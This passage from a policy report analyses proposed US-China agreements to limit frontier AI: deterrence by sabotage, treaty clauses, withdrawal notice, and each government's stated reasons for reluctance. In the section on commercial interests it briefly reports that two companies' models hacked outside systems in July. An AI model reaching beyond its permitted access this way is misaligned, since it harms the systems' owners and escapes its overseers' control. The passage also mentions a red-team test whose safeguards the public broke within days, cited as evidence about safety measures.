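Better security would have a similar effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if developers make their projects resistant to hackers and spies, only missile strikes would remain as a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. This advice is awkward for a leading power that wants to stop thieves from copying its model weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also warns that publicly naming AI facilities as strategic assets could advertise their value and their weakness.

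Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger of war comes from racing to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that agreed steps and inspections would reduce it. They do not think red lines need to be exact, since the United States has never said precisely which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack. They add that even a rival that ignored the threats would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down. They also reject comparisons with nuclear retaliation, because MAIM aims to stop a project before it succeeds, and this can work even if nobody can prove who was responsible.

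The comparison with the power grid is weak, because everyone notices a blackout, while a company could automate its research without outsiders knowing. But Hendrycks and Khoja also say that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification, and they describe its tools as scaffolding for enforceable agreements. MAIM therefore works better as support for an agreement than as a substitute for one. A treaty can set the visible line that MAIM lacks, for example by banning large undeclared clusters. MIRI recommends drawing red lines early, at chip production or the concentration of compute. The possibility of sabotage can then discourage a country from crossing the line.

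Some researchers at RAND would rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threatening preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience. A country confident that it could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack, and its rival would gain less by attacking it.

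### A treaty that permits attacks

Article XII of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement lets any member take "Protective Actions" when credible evidence shows that a government or private group is working on superintelligence or is about to start, whether or not its country has joined. Members may hack the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. Except in an emergency, they must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They must limit harm to civilians and publish a statement of what they are attacking and what would make them stop. They may not annex territory or try to overthrow a government. The other members promise not to treat the attack as aggression or retaliate for it.

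MIRI's *Summary* says the treaty aims to prevent war by giving frightened governments alternatives such as inspections and a procedure for disputes. The full draft says deterrence is central to the agreement and cites the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

In 1946, Bernard Baruch wanted to remove the veto over punishment. Article XII keeps the veto but makes it matter less by letting each member act alone. The attacker judges the evidence for itself, and the council reviews the attack only afterward. Since the council needs consensus, the United States or China could veto a finding that its own attack was unjustified. The legal basis is also doubtful, because the draft cites Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack.

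The precedents are attacks on countries without nuclear weapons. Neither Washington nor Beijing would likely keep a promise not to retaliate after an attack on its own soil. The article is therefore more credible against a third country than between the two governments that matter most.

### Hardware within the other side's reach

Plan A tries to let each country retaliate without attacking the other's territory. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to do this with computers built after the deal. The computers could have kill switches that the rival controls, or they could be located in third countries. The United States would build in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal broke down, each country could destroy the other's new computers without killing anyone.

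This would reverse most of the growth in compute since the deal began. Epoch AI estimates that total compute has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, machines added since the deal began would make up 70 percent of the total after one year and 91 percent after two. But better training methods would remain, as would any copies of the models kept elsewhere.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land rather than as sovereign countries. Host governments would bargain over security guarantees and access to the technology, and might refuse to let a foreign power destroy a site.

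Friedman also doubts that vulnerability makes rivals act more calmly. During a quarrel over Taiwan, each government might fear that the other was about to destroy its computers, and act first. Hospitals and banks might depend on those computers by then. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) examines which computers and kinds of work a country can safely place abroad, and under what conditions. Training clusters suit Plan A's purpose better, because losing them would halt progress without cutting off the public.

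### When the limits should loosen

Finke examined eight comparable agreements, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris climate agreement. None sets criteria for deciding that the agreement has served its purpose and should end. They mainly cover what happens if a country wants to leave before then. An AI agreement needs more than rules for leaving if its limits are meant to be temporary. Finke expects governments to raise a compute cap in steps, and a cap raised high enough would in effect end the agreement.

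He grades possible conditions for raising the cap by how well they track the real danger, how easily everyone can tell that a country has met them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully:

| Condition | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Leaves freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
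| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fixed term is simple, but its end date doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer. Developers who expected the limits to expire could spend the last year preparing to train much larger models, and everyone with a stake in the decision would lobby around the same deadline. A rule that lifts the limits if no incidents have occurred is also easy to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose.

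Expert judgment can consider more evidence. Governments could ask a council of scientists, for example, whether lifting the limits would substantially raise the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years. But the scientists might worry mainly about rogue AI while a government worries about unemployment, or the scientists might be more cautious than the governments that appointed them. A government that expected to disagree with the council might refuse to join the agreement.

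A treaty could leave less to opinion by making measured safety progress a condition for relaxing its limits. It could require a capable model that resists every attempt to make it produce harmful answers, or one whose behavior researchers can fully explain. But measures can mislead. Finke cites a test in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to break a model's safeguards, and none found a way to defeat them on all ten test questions. After the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Companies with money at stake would work hard to pass whatever test a treaty named, whether or not their models became safer.

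Finke therefore proposes that governments agree on limits now and decide later on the conditions for lifting them. The limits would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the governments still could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer also left the hardest decisions for later, but it imposed no binding limits in the meantime.

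Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with no end date. They suggest lifting its restrictions once several conditions are met, including years of success in alignment research, expert agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Either great power could keep the limits in force by refusing to lift them, whereas under Finke's plan a government that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the limits to expire. A leading power that fears an early return to racing more than a long delay should prefer the plan without an end date, but it would have to trust its rival not to block useful AI forever.

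### Leaving with four months' notice

Most of the treaties Finke examined let a country withdraw after a notice period, often by citing "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests. He wants an AI agreement to allow withdrawal too, because a country outside it might catch up with its members. In his example, an outsider has obtained enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is just starting to build the data center. A member that saw this should be able to leave in time to stay ahead.

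The notice period can therefore be no longer than the outsider's construction time. Finke assumes that the limit roughly equals what one American data center contributes to a frontier training run. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale data center takes 12 months, but one developer has already finished a frontier data center in about four, and Finke chooses this more cautious figure. A four-month notice period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

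The calculation works only for a high cap. A run at the MIRI draft's much lower limit needs only a few hundred chips, which an outsider could put in an existing building, so construction would give no warning. Finke also notes that construction may get faster, and that his figure assumes members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth.

A four-month notice period protects a country that wants to leave, but the countries that stay may want longer to prepare. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. If it later worked on superintelligence, the remaining members could still use force against it.

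These terms would make leaving almost pointless, as intended, but the United States and China are unlikely to obey them. A government that had decided to race would gain little by announcing it a year ahead and giving up its chips, so it might cheat in secret instead. Two great powers would do better to agree on a shorter notice period that both would respect, provided that inspectors stay until it ends.

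### If the agreement collapses late

If an agreement fails after a few months, the leading power will have lost some revenue and revealed some information about its chips, but it will still have most of its lead, its researchers and its private methods. After several years, it may have lost much of this. In Gan's example, the time a follower needs to catch up falls by more than half during the first two years of a pause. Under Plan A, American companies would also have published most of their methods, and many of their newest computers might be in Mongolia or fitted with Chinese kill switches.

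The jump in capability when the limits end would also be larger the longer the agreement had lasted. A developer with a million H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in just under three days once a cap of 10^24 FLOP was lifted. If training methods had become three times as efficient each year, that run would be equivalent to 3 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods after one year, and 2.4 × 10^28 after five, or 81 times as much. If limits on research held the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the extra four years would still make the jump about five times as large. Governments would then face much more capable AI within days, during the dispute that had ended the agreement.

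If the agreement collapsed late, the world would at least have had more time to learn how to make AI safe. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wrote that the project expects the treaty to fall apart eventually, so slowing down is useful only if safety research advances faster than AI during the delay. The leading power should therefore insist on large, shared safety programs from the first year. It should also prefer a cap that rises in small steps as the evidence of safety improves, because a collapse would then lead to a smaller jump than it would after a long freeze.

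## Why governments have held back, and what has moved them

Neither the United States nor China has accepted a limit on frontier AI, even one without inspections. In 2025 the United States would not endorse even a broad international statement about AI. By September 2026 it was holding formal talks with China, though *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the talks include no commitment to slow down. Both governments have publicly explained some of their reluctance, but other reasons can be inferred only from their actions.

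### What American officials have said and done

At the Paris summit in February 2025, 61 countries and regional blocs signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States did not sign and, according to Law Gazette, declined to say why. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* relays reports that American officials disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", as BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported. He also warned, according to the German broadcaster DW, that countries choosing cheap technology from some foreign partners would chain themselves to an "authoritarian master". Britain also refused to sign, but complained that the text was too vague about governance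 and avoided hard questions about national security. The declaration set no limits on anyone's AI, so the American refusal is weak evidence of how Washington would treat a verifiable agreement with China.

In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan directs agencies to promote American AI abroad and to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). It also calls for research on controlling AI systems and for testing frontier models for national security risks, so the administration was rejecting international rules more than safety work.

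Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, took this position to the UN Security Council that September. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reported that he rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* adds that he called existential risk an "ideological fixation". He gave his fullest reasons in New Delhi the following February, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). He argued that AI governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He also said that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts out developing countries, and that central control could become a tool of tyranny. He was promoting American AI exports as well. The speech announced financing to help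 other countries buy American AI, and more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live abroad.

On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent made two separate arguments for staying in the race. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, points out that by that reasoning, Chinese cooperation might change the American position. Bessent's second argument was that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). A government that believes this would need to be nearly certain that China was complying, because it would consider the consequences of a mistake unacceptable.

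President Trump has put more weight on keeping the lead. When he agreed to the alert channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Accounts of his November speech in Shenzhen differ on what kind of regulation he opposed. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would stifle AI. Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) says he opposed "globalist" regulation, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also describes his target as global rules. Only Prokerala's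 version would also rule out strict American laws.

The administration has been less hostile to regulation in practice than in its speeches. According to the Center for American Progress, it created what amounts to a secret licensing system for frontier models in 2026. It used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The administration therefore accepts that a government may hold back a dangerous model, but it objects to giving foreign governments a say.

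### Commercial interests and the charge of regulatory capture

AI companies and their investors have a lot to lose from a limit. Kratsios said in February that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Investors who pay that much presumably expect better models every year.

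The companies disagree with one another, however. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' letter about pacing, and after their models hacked outside systems in July, both paused training new models. They largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed Amodei on China and open-source AI all year, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. When the administration considered acting against Chinese open-weight models, American technology companies objected and it held off. Some of the commercial pressure is therefore against controls on China rather than limits at home.

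David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now helps lead the president's council of science advisers, distrusts companies that ask for rules. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told the two companies to slow down if they wished but to stop asking for anything in return. Axios reported in December that he had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape regulation to keep out competitors. He would rather let people sue developers for harm than make developers seek approval. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested someone had "orchestrated" an Anthropic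 researcher's resignation, which set off new calls for reform.

The charge is plausible for an approval system, because a trillion-dollar company can afford lawyers and test engineers more easily than a startup can. It is less plausible for a compute cap, which restricts the largest developers first. Anthropic has a commercial interest in Amodei's demand for tight chip controls, because they hold back its Chinese competitors. Lawsuits come only after the harm, and they would do little about China because an American court has little power over a developer in Hangzhou.

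### What Beijing fears

China's main stated worry is that safety rules would serve to keep it behind. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published two conditions that observers took as Beijing's own. The two sides would first have to separate a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The United States would also have to show that any rules bound its own companies equally, for example by publishing how they identify threats and letting third parties audit them.

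The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has nearly met the second condition, because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require outside audits of frontier models from January 2028. That seems generous, since one state's audits are more than a year away and the federal licensing system is still secret.

American officials have given Beijing reasons to worry. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who said after the May summit that it would be "dumb" to sell the best technology to a country that could copy it and "leapfrog" the United States. It also quotes Bessent's plan to put American best practices and "U.S. values" into AI models and roll them out to the world. It concludes that relaxing a few chip controls has not changed the American aim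 of keeping China from catching up.

Chinese officials reportedly fear that someone could tamper with Nvidia chips or install a hidden means of access before they reach China. Under rules from January 2026, certain chips must pass through the United States for testing on their way there, and part of the sale price goes to the US government. In May, Reuters reported that Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. On that basis, the full order of about 750,000 would have added more than a third to the compute China had at the end of 2025. Nvidia had not delivered any by late May.

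China must have had a serious objection to leave that much compute unbought, but it may not have been fear of tampering. Trump said the Chinese "want to develop their own" chips, and domestic chips already made up more than 41 percent of Chinese shipments in 2025. The Fudan researchers reply that his explanation ignores the American conditions. Fear of tampering and the wish to develop domestic chips probably both played a part. Jointly built and tested hardware could reduce the fear, but it would not make Beijing want to depend on American suppliers.

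Governments may have held back partly to protect secrets, since inspectors might see surveillance systems or count restricted chips, though this motive is inferred. China Focus notes that China's AI safety network includes agencies with direct government ties, so foreign researchers cannot tell whether a Chinese coauthor is giving an independent view.

### Public calls for cooperation

Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for international cooperation on AI. In July 2026 he urged shared rules and technical standards, and said AI must always stay under human control. After the September summit, China's foreign ministry called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" and again asked for the UN to play a central role, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

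Most of these calls are for meetings, standards and access to technology, which would require China to give up little. The CCTV post went further by mentioning "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm, but it did not specify which capabilities or who would do the testing.

China's conduct is mixed, and it has shown more willingness to control its companies than to restrain its security services. In September 2024 it declined to endorse a nonbinding document on military AI that about 60 countries, including the United States, supported in Seoul. Dodge and Hochberg point to a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a few months after China's premier had proposed a world AI organization. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's Claude to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in attacks on about 30 targets, roughly four of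 which succeeded. But Beijing also makes its companies register and test many models before release, which slows them down.

### Whether China keeps its agreements

Dodge and Hochberg write that China has a "consistent history" of escaping the obligations in trade agreements while accepting the benefits. Their footnote gives one example, the decline of the American telecommunications company Lucent. A wider set of cases looks less consistent:

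| Commitment | What China did | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization ruling against its limits on rare earth exports, 2014 | Dropped the limits in 2015 | Trading partners, who could retaliate |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared former production sites and admitted inspectors, though Washington doubts that it declared everything | International inspectors |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | Factories made a banned gas, and the government later cracked down | Scientists measuring the air |
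| Promise to buy more American goods, 2020 | Bought 58 percent of the agreed total | Anyone with trade statistics |
| Promise not to hack companies for commercial gain, 2015 | Attacks fell at first, but by 2018 American officials said China was breaking the promise | Intelligence agencies and security companies |
| Statement that it did not intend to militarize the Spratly Islands, 2015 | Had installed missiles there by 2018 | Satellites |
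| Joint declaration with Britain on Hong Kong, 1984 | Imposed a security law in 2020 that Britain calls a breach | Anyone |

Several of these cases are open to dispute. The pandemic disrupted trade in 2020, the decline in hacking began before the 2015 promise, and Beijing says its Hong Kong law is an internal matter. The list is also selective, so it cannot show how often China complies.

China's record shows that monitoring alone does not ensure compliance. Other countries could see the missiles on the South China Sea islands and the new law in Hong Kong. China went ahead because it cared a great deal about the outcome and expected a weak response. It complied more readily when the stakes were modest and other countries could retaliate or embarrass it. Frontier AI would be a high-stakes case, so an agreement would need a credible response to violations as well as good inspectors.

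Chinese negotiators can make a similar complaint about the United States. Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

### Governments with little say

Most other governments want international rules more than Washington does. They worry about who would write the rules and who would be left out. At a UN Security Council debate in September 2025 (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025), President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud of Somalia warned of "digital colonialism", in which outsiders control a country's technology and data. President Lee Jae-myung of South Korea feared a "silicon curtain" between countries with advanced AI and those without. He also thought trying to reverse technological progress was unrealistic, and wanted countries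 to compete and cooperate at the same time.

A limit on frontier AI could deepen this division. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bars its other members from acquiring them. A cap that left the best existing models in American and Chinese hands would look much the same to Somalia. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Council that the new UN dialogue would give every country a seat at the table. Somalia could voice its views there but would have no influence over training runs in the United States.

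A few governments, including those of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, have more power because their companies supply chips or chipmaking machines that developers cannot easily replace. These governments could help enforce a limit, but their companies would lose sales if it worked. Governments without such industries have less to lose and could still suffer from an accident, so they have good reason to support a limit if they get some of the benefits of AI in return. Kratsios's export program offers them American AI whether or not they support any limits.

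### The Senate and the public

A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs support from both. The Senate approved the 1987 missile treaty by 93 votes to five, but in 1999 it rejected a ban on all nuclear tests, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, according to Parekh, but Republicans will still have more than enough votes to block a treaty. Some Republicans might support a treaty from Trump that they would reject from a Democratic president.

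A president can avoid the two-thirds vote. Congress approved the 1972 freeze on missile launchers through an ordinary resolution, which needs a majority in each house, though ending Senate debate on one now usually takes 60 votes. A political commitment, such as the Iran agreement or the September agreement on AI talks, needs no vote. That made the Iran agreement easy for Trump to leave, and Beijing has reason to expect less from a promise that the next president can drop.

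American polls suggest that voters would tolerate slower progress. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, 80 percent preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, polled 2,000 adults. Sixty-four percent said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Neither question covered the choice Bessent describes, which is whether the United States should stop if China does not.

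There is little comparable evidence from China. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83 percent of respondents in China agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Ipsos surveyed roughly 1,000 people online in each country, and its Chinese respondents were more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. The question was also about everyday products, not frontier AI. In 2023 the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, a Beijing research center, surveyed an unrepresentative sample of 566 people in China. Just over a quarter supported a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, while more than 90 percent wanted an ethics and safety framework for every large model.

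All four polls predate the hacking incidents of July 2026, so opinion may have changed. Support in a poll also doesn't mean that people will base their votes on the issue. Among AI issues, local opposition to data centers has moved American politicians most visibly. State lawmakers are proposing restrictions at a record pace because residents object to the noise, the water use and the effect on electricity bills. Trump has criticized both these efforts and calls to slow AI. Restrictions on construction might slow American developers somewhat, but they would not slow Chinese developers.

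### Which objections verification could answer

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told the Security Council in 2025 that agreements on AI must be verifiable because countries may not trust each other. Distrust is only one of the reasons for reluctance, however:

| Reason | Examples | What better verification could do |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the danger | Kratsios on "speculative risks", Sacks on "panic" | Almost nothing |
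| Expected gain from winning | Trump's wish to preserve American leadership, China's wish to catch up | Little |
| Distrust | Bessent on China refusing to pause, Chinese fears about tampered chips | Remove much of it |
| Cost | Lost sales and investment | Make inspections cheaper, but not replace the lost sales |
| Sovereignty | American rejection of global governance, Chinese objections to American conditions | Help if the devices reveal little, hurt if inspectors need wide access |
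| Domestic politics | The two-thirds vote, pressure from companies | Win over some doubters in the Senate |

Officials who doubt the danger need evidence about AI itself, such as test results or an accident. If they think the risk is imaginary, they will not make sacrifices for an agreement just because it is easy to verify.

The gain from winning is the hardest obstacle to overcome. As the earlier worked example showed, a leader confident of winning may reject an equal split even if it is certain the follower would comply. Such a leader might agree if offered better terms, but not merely because inspectors improved.

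Concerns about sovereignty are easier to accommodate than the speeches suggest. Kratsios attacked international bodies and bureaucracies, but an agreement between two governments that relies on jointly built recorders needs neither. Trump opposes global rules, yet he has agreed to an alert channel with Xi.

### From refusal to talks

The official dialogue on AI lapsed in 2025, and the shift came the next spring. Shortly before the Beijing summit in May, Bessent told Fox Business that the previous month had brought "a step change in the power of one large language model". He did not name the model, but Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April. This advance is the best-documented cause of the shift, because Bessent led the talks and described it himself.

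At the summit Bessent gave two further reasons for talks. He said the United States could hold them because "we are in the lead", and that the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. The Fudan researchers observe that this aim gave the two governments a shared threat to discuss without having to restrain each other. They also read his remarks as the first public American admission that China was a peer in AI, although he had called the Chinese "substantially behind us". Each side could tell its own public that it was negotiating from strength, which may have made the talks easier to start.

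After the September summit, Bessent said future talks could also cover AI agents that nobody can control. The Center for American Progress believes the shock of July's hacking incidents helped bring the two governments together. The timing is consistent with this, but the think tank cites no official who said so. Bessent was still ruling out a pause on 8 September but was open to discussing "shared risks" eight days later (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). The approaching summit could explain that change just as well as the incidents could.

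The other explanations are guesses. Sacks moved to a part-time advisory role in March, which left Bessent as the administration's main voice on AI diplomacy. A one-year trade truce in October 2025 had calmed relations and kept the two economic teams in regular contact. Chinese leaders may have feared that an American company would rush out a model that caused chaos in China and threatened the Communist Party's rule. The Center for American Progress considers this likely but has no direct evidence from inside the Chinese government.

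Academic contacts probably made the shift easier without causing it. China Focus describes how private foundations kept American and Chinese researchers talking while their governments were not. In 2025, for example, 88 researchers from 11 countries, including China and the United States, signed a joint list of priorities for AI safety research. But the essay says such work rarely reaches American policymakers, who take most of their advice from think tanks focused on competition with China. It also warned that there might be no bilateral framework for AI during Trump's term, though Trump and Xi agreed to start one in May.
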